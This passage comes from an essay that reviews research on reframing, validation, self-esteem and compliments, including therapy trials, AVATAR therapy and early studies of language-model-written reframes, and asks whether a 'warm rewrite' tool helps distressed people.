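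The other six sessions focused just as strongly on such links but had a good alliance. Clients and therapists also disagreed in these sessions about whether a particular thought was true, but here the clients had accepted that the thought was worth examining. In five of the six, the therapist also spent time on what the client could do, for instance about a conflict in a marriage.

The correlation of 0.44 is weak evidence on its own. With only 30 clients, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The correlation was significant on only one of three outcome measures. On the Beck Depression Inventory, which clients fill in themselves, it was 0.26 and not significant. At six weeks, when nearly 90% of the improvement had already happened, it was close to zero on both depression scales. It was also no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the quality of the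 alliance (p = .09). They tested whether focusing on these links did more harm when the alliance was poor, and found no significant interaction (p = .13), though a real one could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Some clients may have been hard to help from the beginning, and their therapists may have explained the model more often because nothing else was working. The transcripts are more persuasive than the statistics because they show clients objecting and therapists responding by explaining the model again. But Castonguay and colleagues read the transcripts to explain a result they already had, so other researchers needed to test the explanation on new clients.

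### Repairing the rupture

Therapists call this kind of breakdown a rupture. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) defines it as a deterioration in the alliance between therapist and client that shows up as disagreement about goals, lack of collaboration on tasks or strain in the emotional bond.

Castonguay, Schut and colleagues (2004), in *Integrative Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, tested a treatment designed to handle ruptures differently. Therapists followed Beck's manual until they noticed signs of a rupture, either in the session or in an empathy questionnaire that clients filled in afterwards. They then put the manual aside for a while. Constantino (2008), in *Assimilating Common Factor Treatment Components into Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, describes three steps:

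1. **Invite.** The therapist asks what the client dislikes about the therapy or the therapist.
2. **Empathise.** The therapist tries to understand the client's reaction and encourages them to say more about it.
3. **Disarm.** The therapist admits their own part in the problem, looking for some truth in the criticism even if it seems unfair.

The therapist might have said to the woman who saw her husband, "You've been trying to tell me what happened, and I keep asking about your thoughts. I can see why that's maddening." After the repair, the therapist goes back to cognitive therapy, using the same technique or another one. A therapist who had been disputing a thought might instead help the client plan a difficult conversation.

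The researchers assigned the trial's 28 participants alternately to the treatment or a waiting list. The therapists were seven graduate students, all new to cognitive therapy for depression. Average scores on the Beck Depression Inventory fell from 27.4 to 4.8 among the 11 treated clients in the analysis, and from 27.5 to 17.5 among the 10 on the waiting list. None of the treated clients still met the criteria for major depression, compared with half of the waiting group.

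Those are excellent results for beginners, but standard cognitive therapy also does better than a waiting list, so the trial can't show that the repairs helped. The treatment also lasted about four weeks longer than the wait. In a large earlier trial of standard cognitive therapy, clients who completed treatment ended with an average score of 10.8. Castonguay and colleagues suggest that the repair steps might explain their clients' better average, but they warn against relying on the comparison. Their clients were better educated and more often married than those in the earlier trial, and their therapists had more supervision during the trial.

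Constantino and his team then randomly assigned 22 depressed adults to cognitive therapy with or without the repair steps. The clients who had the repair steps improved more, by a small to medium amount. Fewer of them dropped out, and they rated their therapists as more empathic. This is the right comparison, but 11 people per group are too few to establish a difference of that size.

Larger bodies of evidence are mixed. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* combines 11 studies with 1,314 patients and finds that patients whose ruptures were repaired did better than those whose ruptures were not (r = 0.29). However, patients who are already improving may find it easier to make up with a therapist. Six further studies compared therapists with and without training or supervision in repairing ruptures. The effect on patients was small and not significant (r = 0.11), although it was stronger where the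 training was closer to cognitive behavioural therapy. There is therefore little proof that teaching therapists to repair ruptures makes more patients recover.

Repair may also affect when a reframe is useful. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) collected ratings of what a therapist should do during a rupture. Raters generally thought that pointing out patterns in a client's thoughts or emotions would be less effective during the rupture but effective in later sessions. These ratings are judgments rather than measured outcomes, but they match the transcripts from 1996.

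In *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) found that the therapeutic alliance predicts outcome about as well in internet-based therapy (r = 0.275) as elsewhere. But a tone button has no procedure for detecting a rupture in that alliance.

### Validation and change together

The psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation central to dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which treats suicidal behaviour and borderline personality disorder, a condition involving intense and unstable emotions.

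*The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises Linehan's theory of how borderline personality disorder develops. Some children are predisposed to have trouble managing their emotions. If their caregivers keep invalidating what they feel, the child's difficulties and the caregivers' responses make each other worse over the years. The theory predicts that these people will be especially sensitive to invalidation as adults. Linehan describes invalidation as communicating that someone is wrong about their own experience.

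A therapist who tells a client that a thought is distorted comes close to invalidating the client. Many clients can hear it as a comment on one thought, but someone who grew up being told that they were overreacting has more reason to hear the same message again. In Linehan's theory, invalidation also intensifies the emotion, which makes it harder for the client to learn ways of managing it. A therapy that aims only at change could therefore fail the clients who most need help.

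DBT therapists therefore balance acceptance with asking the client to change. According to Castonguay and colleagues, Linehan's acceptance techniques require the therapist to look for what is reasonable in a client's behaviour even when it harms the client, to accept the client's hostility and to admit mistakes.

Ruth, for example, called herself a complete failure over a late report. A therapist could say, "Of course you felt ashamed when that email came. You'd known since Wednesday that the report would be late." This connects her shame to something that really happened without agreeing that she is a failure. The two of them can then look at the much larger conclusion she drew from it. Similarly, a therapist could tell the woman who saw her husband that anyone would be shaken by such a sight, without knowing whether he was having an affair.

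All of this is a theory about why validation should help. Kuo and colleagues say researchers have done little to test how or why it works.

### What experimenters found when they validated people

Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) describes three experiments with 307 undergraduates. The students spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time they had felt intensely angry, for example at an unfaithful partner or a thief. They then described it to an experimenter, who gave either validating or invalidating replies at random. Validating replies included "Of course you'd be angry about that," while invalidating ones included "That doesn't sound like anger" and "Why would that make you so angry?"

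Positive emotions dropped in all the students during the writing. They returned to their starting level or higher in the students who received validation, but did not recover in the others. The researchers also tracked overall mood in two of the experiments. It returned to normal after validation and generally kept getting worse after invalidation. Negative emotions did not differ significantly between the groups. Validation seems to have helped the students' positive emotions recover without making them less angry.

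The invalidating replies were also unusually blunt. A therapist who says "That doesn't sound like anger" denies that the client is angry, whereas a competent reframe accepts the feeling and offers another view of its cause. The experiments show that a rude listener is worse than an understanding one, but not how a tactful reframe would compare with either.

Kuo and colleagues got a stranger result. They had 126 students in Toronto listen to two recorded scenes and imagine themselves in each one. In one, the student's mother rejects them over low exam marks, and in the other, they make serious social mistakes at a job interview. After each scene, the students rated 12 emotions, and a computer picked out the strongest. The validating message on the screen said that 90% of others had reported the same emotion, and the invalidating message said that only 10% had. Every student saw both messages,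 in random order, for ten seconds each. Throughout the session, they rated how they felt by turning a dial from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive).

The average rose from 4.34 to 5.46 after the invalidating message but did not change significantly after the validating one (4.07 to 4.21). The students felt better after the computer told them that hardly anyone shared their reaction, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

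Kuo and colleagues suggest that the message came as a relief after an unpleasant recording, or that it surprised or interested the students. It may also not have invalidated them, since calling a feeling rare doesn't imply that it is wrong, and some people like to be unusual. In earlier experiments that they review, where people got repeated feedback during stressful tasks, invalidation did make people more agitated. One of those experiments included a neutral response, and validation did no better. Avoiding invalidation may therefore matter more than adding validation.

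Students who had more difficulty managing their emotions gained more from the validating message when their strongest feeling was shame or sadness, and less when it was fear. The researchers conclude that for such people it might be best to validate shame before challenging the thoughts behind it. That agrees with Linehan, but it is a lot to conclude from a ten-second message, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

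### Reframes that did better than sympathy

If reframing were dismissive by nature, people should feel worse after a reframe than after simple sympathy. Two experiments found the reverse.

Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, had 115 people, mostly students, write for 15 minutes about a very stressful event in their lives. Half wrote about their deepest emotions, and the other half wrote more analytically about the event's consequences, its challenges and opportunities, and how they had coped. Most participants then received a reply that the researchers had written in advance but presented as coming from another participant.

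The sender of the sympathetic reply said that the event must have been intense, and that they had been through something similar and understood how it felt. The sender of the reappraisal reply admired how the writer had dealt with the situation, and said that learning from such experiences is important and that the writer would know better how to handle the next one. A third group got no reply.

Among people who had written about their emotions, negative emotion afterwards averaged 1.64 on a five-point scale with the reappraisal reply, 2.35 with the sympathetic reply and 2.19 with no reply. The sympathetic reply therefore did no better than no reply. Headaches and similar symptoms followed a similar pattern. Among people who had written analytically, the reply made no significant difference, perhaps because they had already done the reappraising themselves.

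This finding counts against the view that validation is always the safer choice, but the study has limits. Batenburg and Das used only one message of each kind, and the reappraisal message also contained praise, which might cheer people up by itself. The sympathetic message was vague enough to fit any story, so participants who had just described a death or a divorce might well have doubted that anyone had read what they wrote. The study also measured emotions straight away, with no follow-up, so it can't show whether people took the message in.

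Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, did follow people up, and they separated empathy from reframing. Their 89 participants watched a distressing film about children forced into prostitution, cruelty to animals at livestock markets, and Nazi concentration camps. Each then talked about it for five to ten minutes with someone close to them, usually a friend. Nils and Rimé had secretly told some of these listeners to be warm and sympathetic, and others to be detached. They had also told half of each group to offer a more hopeful view of the film, for example by pointing out that such pictures had helped to close the markets and bring Nazis to trial, and that human beings also develop vaccines and help the homeless.

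Two days later, 81 of the participants came back and watched the film again. They rated how much it upset them on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Listener's manner | With reframing | Without reframing |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 6.09 | 7.15 |
| Detached | 5.30 | 7.02 |

Reframing made the film less upsetting whether the listener was warm or detached. Participants who heard the hopeful view also thought better of human nature than the others did. That is closer to taking in the reframe than a passing change of mood would be, although the belief was about people in general, not themselves.

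Warmth had different effects. Right after the conversation, participants with a warm listener felt closer to that person and less lonely, but they were also more upset by the film. None of these effects was detectable two days later, yet these participants tended to say that the conversation had done them more good. Similarly, Batenburg and Das found that people rated the two replies as equally supportive, and that these ratings had almost no relation to how people felt. Users' own reports are apparently a poor measure of whether a kind message helped them.

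Nils and Rimé explain the difference by arguing that people set off the same emotion again when they retell an event and still see it the same way. Sympathy makes them feel less alone with the emotion but leaves its cause in place, while seeing the event differently can change that cause.

But the instructions required listeners who offered the hopeful view, including the detached ones, to first insist that the participant's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate". Every reframe therefore came with validation, even when the listener's voice was flat. The experiment shows that reframing can work without warmth, but it didn't test reframing without validation.

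### Order, tone and fit

Reframing itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The woman who saw her husband and the people who watched the film all heard someone suggest another way of looking at something terrible, and only the woman resisted it. The order of events may partly explain this. Batenburg and Das found that reframing helped only people who had just spent 15 minutes writing about their feelings. In the film experiment, the listeners first asked participants what they had seen and which part had shocked them most, whereas the woman never got to finish her story.

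Nils and Rimé recommend sympathy soon after an event and reframing later, because people in the middle of a crisis are rarely ready to change their view. Their own participants benefited from a reframe within minutes, but they were reacting to a film, which is easier to see differently than one's own marriage. Neither experiment compared reframing first with validating first, so the evidence for a particular order is still indirect.

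Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis (2023), in *How to Improve Others' Emotions*, studied the role of the listener's manner. They put 242 students, all strangers, into pairs for six-minute video calls in which one student talked about something stressful, such as money, grades or a breakup. The other student later reported how much they had tried to change how the speaker saw the situation, to accept the speaker's emotions, and to get the speaker to hide or drop those emotions.

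Speakers felt somewhat better when their partner used more reappraisal (r = 0.24 with positive emotions and −0.22 with negative ones). Acceptance had no direct link to how they felt. Speakers also rated their partner's responsiveness, meaning how far they felt cared for, understood and valued. These ratings were higher when partners used more reappraisal or acceptance, and lower when they tried more to suppress emotion. Responsiveness was strongly linked to positive emotions (0.64). A reframe may therefore help partly because it shows that someone has thought about the speaker's problem.

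The study is correlational. The researchers had planned an experiment and gave listeners different goals, but the instructions had no effect because most listeners wanted to cheer the speaker up anyway. The same person also rated both the partner and their own feelings, so a good mood could have raised both scores. But trained observers independently rated the reappraisal from the videos, with similar results. Listeners also reported accepting the speaker's emotions, averaging almost 6 on a 7-point scale, so most of the reframes came with acceptance.

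Some of the replies that Jurkiewicz and colleagues count as suppression look kind on paper. One listener said, "I mean I'm sure you did okay." Another said that a lot of people were going through the same thing, and the researchers note that the tone was dismissive. Yet Kuo and colleagues used nearly the same message, that 90% of others felt the same, as their example of validation. Someone told that "lots of people feel this way" can hear that they are normal or that they should stop complaining. In conversation, they can usually tell which is meant from the speaker's tone of voice. A written rewrite has no tone of voice, so readers have to imagine one, and people who expect to be brushed off may imagine a dismissive one.

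The successes probably differed from the failure mainly in how the reframe treated the person's account of what happened. In the film experiment, listeners accepted that the animals had suffered and added that the market had since closed. The reappraisal reply in the writing experiment likewise didn't question the stressful event. The woman's therapist, however, treated her belief about her husband as the problem, which cast doubt on what she was trying to report. A rewrite in which Ruth reads that deadlines are only numbers makes the same mistake in a friendlier tone, because it treats what upset her as unimportant.

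Reframing may also suit some emotions better than others. Jurkiewicz and colleagues cite research in which people found written advice to reappraise less helpful for anxiety than for sadness. They suggest that people who are highly anxious or angry can feel demeaned when someone else reinterprets their experience. Validation can also be a problem when someone is afraid. Kuo and colleagues point out that hearing that everyone else is afraid may simply confirm that there is a threat. A frightened person may first need to find out whether the danger is real, and a model can't determine that from their message alone.

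## Who can take in kind words, and how fast

Whether someone believes a kind sentence seems to depend largely on what they already think of themselves. Ruth meets most of her deadlines, so with a little evidence she can probably accept that one late report doesn't make her a complete failure. Someone who has felt like a failure since childhood would probably find that harder to accept, because they see a lifetime of evidence against it.

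### Praise gets a second look

The psychologist William Swann proposed in 1983 that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they see themselves badly. He called this self-verification. Ashokkumar and Swann explain why in *The Saboteur Within*. Children form their self-views from how other people treat them, then rely on those views to predict how people will behave and decide how to act in return. A stable self-view is useful for this even when it is unflattering. Praise that contradicts that self-view makes the world less predictable, so a person who feels worthless may recoil from it.

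But nearly everyone also likes praise. Ashokkumar and Swann reconcile the two reactions by arguing that they happen at different speeds. A person only has to notice that a compliment is positive to enjoy it, but checking whether it fits their self-view takes more time and attention.

Swann and his colleagues tested this by having people choose whether to meet someone who had evaluated them favourably or unfavourably. When rushed, people picked the favourable evaluator whatever they thought of themselves. With time to think, those with negative self-views chose the unfavourable one. Keeping a phone number in mind while choosing had much the same effect as being rushed. In another study, participants thought aloud as they decided. One said the favourable evaluation "sounds good" but doubted that it was correct, and added that the critical evaluator "seems to know more about me".

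People who rate a warm rewrite right after reading it may therefore be reporting only their first reaction, before they have compared the rewrite with what they believe about themselves.

Ashokkumar and Swann also cite research on couples. Married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought well of them, while people who were dating preferred partners who thought well of them, even if their own self-views were negative. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that daters mostly want to keep the relationship alive, and start wanting to feel known once it seems secure.

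Marigold, Holmes and Ross explain the resistance differently in *More Than Words* (2007). They argue that people with low self-esteem would much rather hear good things than bad, but hold back from trusting praise because it would hurt to be wrong. Marigold (2008), in *Overcoming Acceptance Insensitivity*, supports this view with a study that compared compliments to the participants themselves with compliments to other people. She concludes that people with low self-esteem are protecting themselves and don't have a general bias against praise. The study does rule out a general bias, but Swann's theory is also about praise of oneself, so it predicts the same pattern.

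A compliment on its own offers neither evidence that it is accurate nor reassurance that the good opinion will last. Evidence should help if Swann is right that people reject kind words because they seem inaccurate. But if Marigold is right that people reject them because believing them seems risky, the reader may need the reassurance.

### "At least you learned something"

In 2014, Marigold and her colleagues published six experiments on comforting a friend. They compared positive reframing with negative validation, and Pacific Standard's *Your Gloomy Friends Don’t Want Cheering Up* quotes their definitions of both. Positive reframing meant reassuring someone that a bad event would help them grow, that things would very likely improve and that the problem was minor. Negative validation meant telling them that their feelings or actions were normal and appropriate, and acknowledging how hard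 the situation was. The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* gives "at least you learned something" as an example of positive reframing and "that really sucks" as an example of negative validation.

Truthdig's *Don’t Try to Cheer Me Up, Man* describes experiments with about 1,000 people in all, aged 18 to 30. In one, participants imagined talking to a friend after a break-up or a bad grade. In another, they told a real friend how they felt.

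Gizmodo's *Stop Telling People To 'Cheer Up'* reports that participants with low self-esteem found encouragement far less helpful than validation, while those with high self-esteem tended to respond well to both. The researchers' explanation is that reassurance can suggest a lack of understanding. If someone is nervous about a job interview and their partner says it will be fine, they may conclude that the partner thinks their anxiety is unfounded.

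The University of Waterloo's *Not everyone wants cheering up, new study suggests* reports that people who tried to cheer up a friend with low self-esteem often felt worse about themselves afterwards. They also tended to think the conversation had gone badly, and some found supporting such friends frustrating and tiring. Supporters said they understood that pessimists wouldn't respond well to positivity, but they were positive with them anyway. In one experiment, they showed more sympathy to people with high self-esteem, who needed it less.

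A warm rewrite could set off the same cycle between friends. Suppose Ruth tells a friend that she feels useless, and the friend drafts a reply and presses a tone button that adds a silver lining. Ruth dismisses it, and the friend feels rebuffed and writes less next time.

These experiments are weaker evidence against reframing in general. Telling someone that their problem is minor is closer to invalidation than to the reframing in Nils and Rimé's film experiment, where listeners accepted the viewer's emotions first.

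Much of the evidence also comes from people's ratings of what they found helpful at the time. Batenburg and Das found that such ratings had almost no relation to how people felt after reading a reply. So the 2014 experiments are better evidence of what people with low self-esteem welcome than of what makes them feel better. Still, a person who thinks a reply shows no understanding of their problem is unlikely to accept what it says about them.

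### Repeating that you are lovable

A model may turn a self-attack into a cheerful first-person sentence of the kind self-help books have recommended for decades. Joanne Wood, Elaine Perunovic and John Lee tested one such sentence in *Positive self-statements* (2009).

In the first experiment, some participants repeated "I'm a lovable person" and others did not. Among participants with low self-esteem, those who repeated it felt worse afterward than those who didn't. Repeating it slightly helped participants with high self-esteem. In the second experiment, some participants focused on how the sentence was true, and others on how it was both true and not true. People with low self-esteem felt better when they considered both.

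Medical Xpress' *The problem with self-help books* (2009) gives the researchers' explanation. A person who doubts that they are lovable hears the sentence and thinks of reasons it is false, and these can overwhelm the positive thoughts. If the person has been told to think only positive thoughts, failing to do so may itself be discouraging.

This result became famous, but it may not be reliable. In *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, Flynn and Bordieri (2020) randomly assigned about 225 people to repeat a positive affirmation or make no statement. The groups did not differ in mood or in how they felt about themselves, regardless of whether people started with high or low self-esteem. A second study, with 237 people, compared affirmations with writing about one's values and also found no differences. It had no group that did neither,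 so it can't show whether the affirmations helped, hurt or did nothing.

*The complex science of positive affirmations, and why they occasionally backfire* (Fraser, 2026) describes a review of 67 studies, which found that affirmations slightly improved how people saw themselves and connected with others. Overall, this gives little support to either the warning that kind sentences make insecure people feel worse or the expectation that they do much good. A model that tells every unhappy user that they are lovable probably won't help or harm most of them much.

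The second experiment from 2009 is more interesting for a rewrite, but Flynn and Bordieri did not repeat its comparison. If people with low self-esteem do feel better when they are also allowed to think about how a kind statement is untrue, that fits the thought record, which has a place for the evidence on each side. "I missed this deadline, and I meet most of my deadlines" includes evidence on both sides, unlike "I'm awesome." But this is weak support, because it comes from one experiment in a paper whose other main result failed to replicate.

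### A compliment that got through

Seven years before the work on cheering people up, Marigold and two colleagues found a way to get people with low self-esteem to accept a kind remark. The three experiments in *More Than Words* used compliments the participants had received in real life. Students in romantic relationships recalled something nice their partner had said about them and wrote down a few cue words for it. Different students then got different instructions for describing it in more detail.

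Some participants described the concrete details of a partner's compliment, such as the exact words, where the couple were and what they were wearing. Others had to "Explain why your partner admired you" and describe what the compliment meant to them and to the relationship. In the first experiment, with 53 students, those with low self-esteem felt better about themselves if they had written about the meaning rather than the details. However, the overall test for a difference between people with low and high self-esteem was only marginally significant.

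The second experiment (119 students) added a group with no special instructions. The third (90 students) replaced the concrete group with one that had to consider *whether* the compliment showed admiration and *whether* it was meaningful. Students rated how secure they felt in the relationship on a scale from 1 to 7, and did so again about two weeks later, in the second experiment before anyone reminded them of the compliment:

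| Instruction | Low self-esteem, first session | Low self-esteem, two weeks later | High self-esteem, first session |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| No special instructions | 5.24 | 5.49 | 6.18 |
| Describe the details | 5.04 | 5.16 | 5.94 |
| Explain what it meant | 6.23 | 6.34 | 5.93 |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| No special instructions | 4.96 | 5.06 | 5.82 |
| Consider whether it meant anything | 5.33 | 5.64 | 6.25 |
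| Explain what it meant | 6.03 | 6.26 | 5.81 |

The follow-up used a shorter questionnaire, so it is fairer to compare the instructions within each session than to compare scores across sessions. At both sessions, students with low self-esteem who had explained what the compliment meant felt about as secure as those with high self-esteem. One short writing task seems to have had an effect that lasted two weeks, which is much closer to taking the compliment in than a better mood right after writing would be. In a later experiment in Marigold's thesis, the partners of such participants also reported better behaviour from them two weeks on.

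So resistance to kind words can weaken, but the third experiment shows how easily it comes back. Both groups wrote equally abstract descriptions, and the only difference was that one instruction assumed the partner's admiration while the other opened it to doubt. Marigold and colleagues think this assumption made the exercise work, because it didn't prompt students to start judging their own worth.

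This result is a problem for the view that clients should test everything for themselves. A therapist using Socratic questions might ask whether a compliment meant something, and in this experiment that question removed the benefit. But an instruction that works by discouraging doubt might work just as well for a compliment that meant nothing. Marigold and colleagues have a reasonable answer for their own study: they cite research in which people with low self-esteem underestimated how much their partners loved them, so the students' beliefs probably became more accurate. No similar research supports a model's rewrite of a message from a stranger.

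The students also chose the compliment and supplied the reasons for it themselves, which Marigold and colleagues suspect helped. When an experimenter tells someone that they are considerate, the person searches their memory and finds times when they weren't. If they start from a specific compliment and generalize from it, they may not begin that search.

Findings on whether it helps to think abstractly about compliments appear to conflict. Ashokkumar and Swann cite later experiments by Kille and colleagues in which people with low self-esteem enjoyed compliments more when they thought about them concretely rather than abstractly. Their explanation depends on what the person is thinking about abstractly. Thinking about why a partner admires you draws attention to the partner's lasting regard, whereas thinking about what the praise implies about your character ("I am a thoughtful person") conflicts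 with what you already believe. A compliment about one action can avoid that conflict because you can accept it without revising your whole self-view.

For Ruth, this favours "You met ten deadlines this year" over "You're a reliable person". Ashokkumar and Swann also suggest confirming part of the person's negative self-view while pointing out something positive. But they caution that such framings have so far had only short-term effects, and that psychologists still know very little about how to raise self-esteem permanently.

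The 2007 results have other limits. Nearly all the students were dating rather than married, and Swann's research suggests that married people may be harder to persuade. Marigold and colleagues left Asian students out of their analyses because those students scored lower on self-esteem in the first study and might have understood the questions differently. With them included, the results were weaker but generally in the same direction. "Low self-esteem" also meant low for a university student. Even without any help, these students rated their security at about 5 out of 7, so they were not in despair.

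Most importantly for a warm rewrite, each compliment came from someone who knew the student and chose to give it. If a filter turns an ex-partner's insult into praise, a reader who did the exercise would be inventing reasons for admiration the ex-partner doesn't feel.

### When kindness is frightening

Some people find kind words distressing as well as hard to believe. Ashokkumar and Swann quote the memoir of Tara Westover, who grew up with an abusive family. When a professor praised her, she wanted him to shout at her: "Praise was a poison to me; I choked on it."

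Paul Gilbert, a British clinical psychologist, calls these reactions fear of compassion. He developed compassion-focused therapy for people with a lot of shame and self-criticism, many of whom could produce a balanced thought but got no comfort from it. In 2011, Gilbert and his colleagues published questionnaires that measure fear of receiving compassion from others, giving it to oneself, and showing it to other people. In their student sample, those who feared compassion from others or from themselves also tended to be more self-critical and more depressed, but the students were surveyed at only one point in time, so the study can't show which came first.

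Gilbert gives several reasons for the fear. If the people who cared for a child also hurt them, closeness may later make that person expect harm again. Kindness may also make people grieve for what they never had. Others believe they don't deserve it, or that they will become lazy or weak without their self-criticism. Someone with this last belief may reject a warm rewrite because they think the harsh version keeps them going.

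Some laboratory findings support this. In a study that Ashokkumar and Swann describe, people with negative self-views responded to positive feedback with blood-pressure changes, facial expressions and posture that the researchers read as signs of threat. Negative feedback produced signs of readiness to act. In another study, people with low self-esteem reported anxiety after a success.

Therapists can still be warm toward such a person. Compassion-focused therapists treat the fear as part of the problem and introduce kindness gradually, often by explaining why self-criticism develops before asking anyone to be gentle with themselves. Fraser suggests phrases such as "this is hard" or "anyone would feel this way" in place of upbeat affirmations. These phrases validate the feeling without making a claim about the person's worth, so the person doesn't have to change what they believe about themselves.

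### Making the inner critic answer

Some therapists go further and let the harsh voice speak before anyone tries to soften it. In two-chair work, which Leslie Greenberg and his colleagues adapted from Gestalt therapy for what they now call emotion-focused therapy, a client acts out both sides of an argument with themselves. With Ruth it might go like this:

1. Ruth sits in one chair as her own critic and speaks to the empty chair opposite. "You're a complete failure. You knew on Wednesday and you hid."
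2. She moves to the other chair, and the therapist asks what it is like to hear that. At first she may simply agree. The therapist stays with her until she can say how much it hurts.
3. The therapist asks what she needs from the critic. "I need you to stop calling me names. I can't think when you do that."
4. She goes back to the critic's chair and answers. The critic may attack again, in which case they repeat the earlier steps. Or she may find herself saying, "I'm frightened that you'll lose your job."

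Greenberg calls this last change softening. The therapist doesn't write the kinder line and can't be sure it will come. Ruth says it herself, after she has heard the criticism in full and answered it. The new line keeps the critic's original worry about the late report. Once Ruth knows about that worry, she and the critic can agree on something, such as warning her manager earlier.

A good model might turn "You're a complete failure" into "I'm frightened that you'll lose your job", but Ruth would be reading a guess about her motives. If her critic turned out to speak with her father's contempt rather than fear, the model's version would be wrong, and she would have found that out in the chair.

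It is hard to say how much the softening itself contributes, because researchers have mostly tested two-chair work in small studies or as one part of a longer therapy. Clients who reach a softening may also have had milder self-criticism from the start.

### An avatar that backs down

AVATAR therapy is closer to a warm rewrite, because another person and a computer produce the softer words. It is for people with psychosis who hear insulting or threatening voices. About a quarter of people with psychotic conditions keep hearing voices despite treatment (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018, *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis*).

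Julian Leff invented AVATAR therapy in 2008. The client talks to an avatar, a digital figure that represents the voice they hear, and the therapist speaks both as the avatar and as themselves. *Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices*, the plan for a later trial, describes two phases over six sessions. In the first phase, the avatar is hostile and the client practises standing up to it. In the second, the avatar concedes, and the client and therapist turn to other matters, including what the client believes about the voice.

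The therapist controls the avatar and plans for it to become less hostile. But from the client's side, they hear the abuse, answer it, and the avatar softens in response.

The 2018 trial compared AVATAR therapy with supportive counselling. At 12 weeks, voices were less frequent and less distressing in the AVATAR group than in the counselling group, and *Optimising AVATAR therapy* calls the fall "rapid and substantial". Counselling is a fairly demanding comparison, because those clients also had a therapist's attention. Craig (2025), in *AVATAR therapy*, notes that the trial ran at a single site and that six sessions left little time for each client's own history.

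A larger trial followed, with results in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (2024). It randomly assigned 345 people to their usual treatment alone or with one of two forms of AVATAR therapy. The brief form had six sessions and concentrated on facing the voice, assertiveness and self-esteem. The extended form had twelve, starting in the same way and then adding a second phase based on the individual client. The table gives the difference in voice-related distress compared with usual treatment, with *d* in brackets:

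| Form | After 16 weeks | After 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | −1.05 points (0.38) | −0.62 points (0.22), not significant |
| Extended | −1.60 points (0.58) | −1.06 points (0.38), not significant |

Both forms had a small to moderate benefit at first, but by 28 weeks there was no longer clear evidence of one. For the extended form, the true difference at 28 weeks could plausibly have been anywhere from a 2.7-point reduction to a 0.6-point increase. The comparison was also easier to beat than in 2018, because people who had only their usual treatment didn't get the extra hours with a therapist.

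Researchers also asked participants about their voices in daily life. *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life* covers 200 people, who completed about 40% of the questionnaires. People who received the extended form of the therapy reported less distress in the moment at both 16 and 28 weeks, while those who received the brief form didn't. Both groups thought of the voice as less powerful when it was on their mind but not speaking.

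People did not report responding to their voices more assertively, although they had practised assertiveness, so it is not clear that standing up to the avatar is the part of the therapy that works. Their beliefs about what the voice intended also stayed the same. They seem to have found the voice less powerful without deciding that it meant well.

A warm rewrite makes the speaker sound friendly, but it doesn't make an unfriendly speaker matter less to the listener.

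### Going from abuse to warmth in one step

In both therapies, the client hears the hostile words and replies to them before the hostility softens. A one-step rewrite removes those words, so the client has nothing to reply to. If Ruth types "I'm a complete failure" and reads a gentle sentence a second later, she hasn't said how much the insult hurts or what she needs instead. She may like the gentle sentence and still criticize herself in the same way that night.

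A tool could copy some of the order by leaving Ruth's sentence on the screen, asking what she would say back to it, and offering a softer version only after she had answered. It could also offer that version as a question about her motives, which she could correct. This seems sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The AVATAR trials compared the therapy with counselling or usual treatment, and had no group in which the avatar was kind from the beginning, so they can't show that the hostile phase was necessary. The hours with a therapist, or the chance to talk about the voice at all, might explain much of the benefit.

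The hostile phase could also do harm without a therapist. In AVATAR therapy, the therapist speaks the insults while watching the client and can stop. Someone alone with an app that repeats their worst thoughts might just feel abused.

The comparison is weakest for messages from other people. Ruth's critic and the avatar can change because Ruth speaks for one and the therapist speaks for the other. The mother who texted about the inhaler is a separate person, so her opinion of the father will stay the same however assertively he answers a softened version of her message. If he then treats her as someone who has backed down, he will be wrong about her, whereas the AVATAR client knows that a therapist is speaking.

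Many readers may not need stages. Students with high self-esteem felt secure in their relationships without any special instructions, and in the 2014 experiments, people with high self-esteem took encouragement and sympathy equally well. For them, a kind and accurate sentence may be enough on first reading. But you can't tell from a single self-critical message whether its writer is having a bad day or has thought this way for decades, and people who have thought this way for decades are more likely to need the slower approach.

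## What happens when people read reframes written by a language model

Since 2023, researchers have shown model-written reframes to thousands of people, many of whom were looking for help at the time. They usually asked whether people liked a reframe or how they felt right after reading it. Both are easier to measure than uptake, which requires people to believe the reframe and keep believing it.

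### Two studies on a mental health website

Ashish Sharma, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues did much of the early work. For *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, they collected 600 examples from mental health practitioners, each with a situation, a negative thought and a reframe. For each new thought, their system retrieved relevant examples and used them to guide the model. The system could also adjust seven qualities of the reframe, including how empathic, specific and positive it was.

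More than 2,000 visitors to a large mental health website then took part in a randomised study of what makes a good reframe. They preferred highly empathic or specific reframes to overly positive ones, so a tone button that produces the most cheerful version may not give people what they want. But the study doesn't show that the preferred reframes helped more, because ratings of supportive replies can be a poor guide to how people feel afterwards.

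A year later, Sharma's team published a larger study, *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*. This time they built a tool that takes the user through part of a thought record:

1. The user writes down the negative thought, the situation and the emotion.
2. The model suggests "thinking traps" that the thought may contain, such as predicting the future or imagining the worst.
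3. The model suggests reframes. The user can ask for more of them, or for one that is more empathic, personal or actionable.

In the worked example, a doctoral student whose project has gone badly thinks "I'll never complete my PhD". The reframe is that the project did not work out but produced hypotheses for the next one. This is balanced, although it depends on the student really having those hypotheses.

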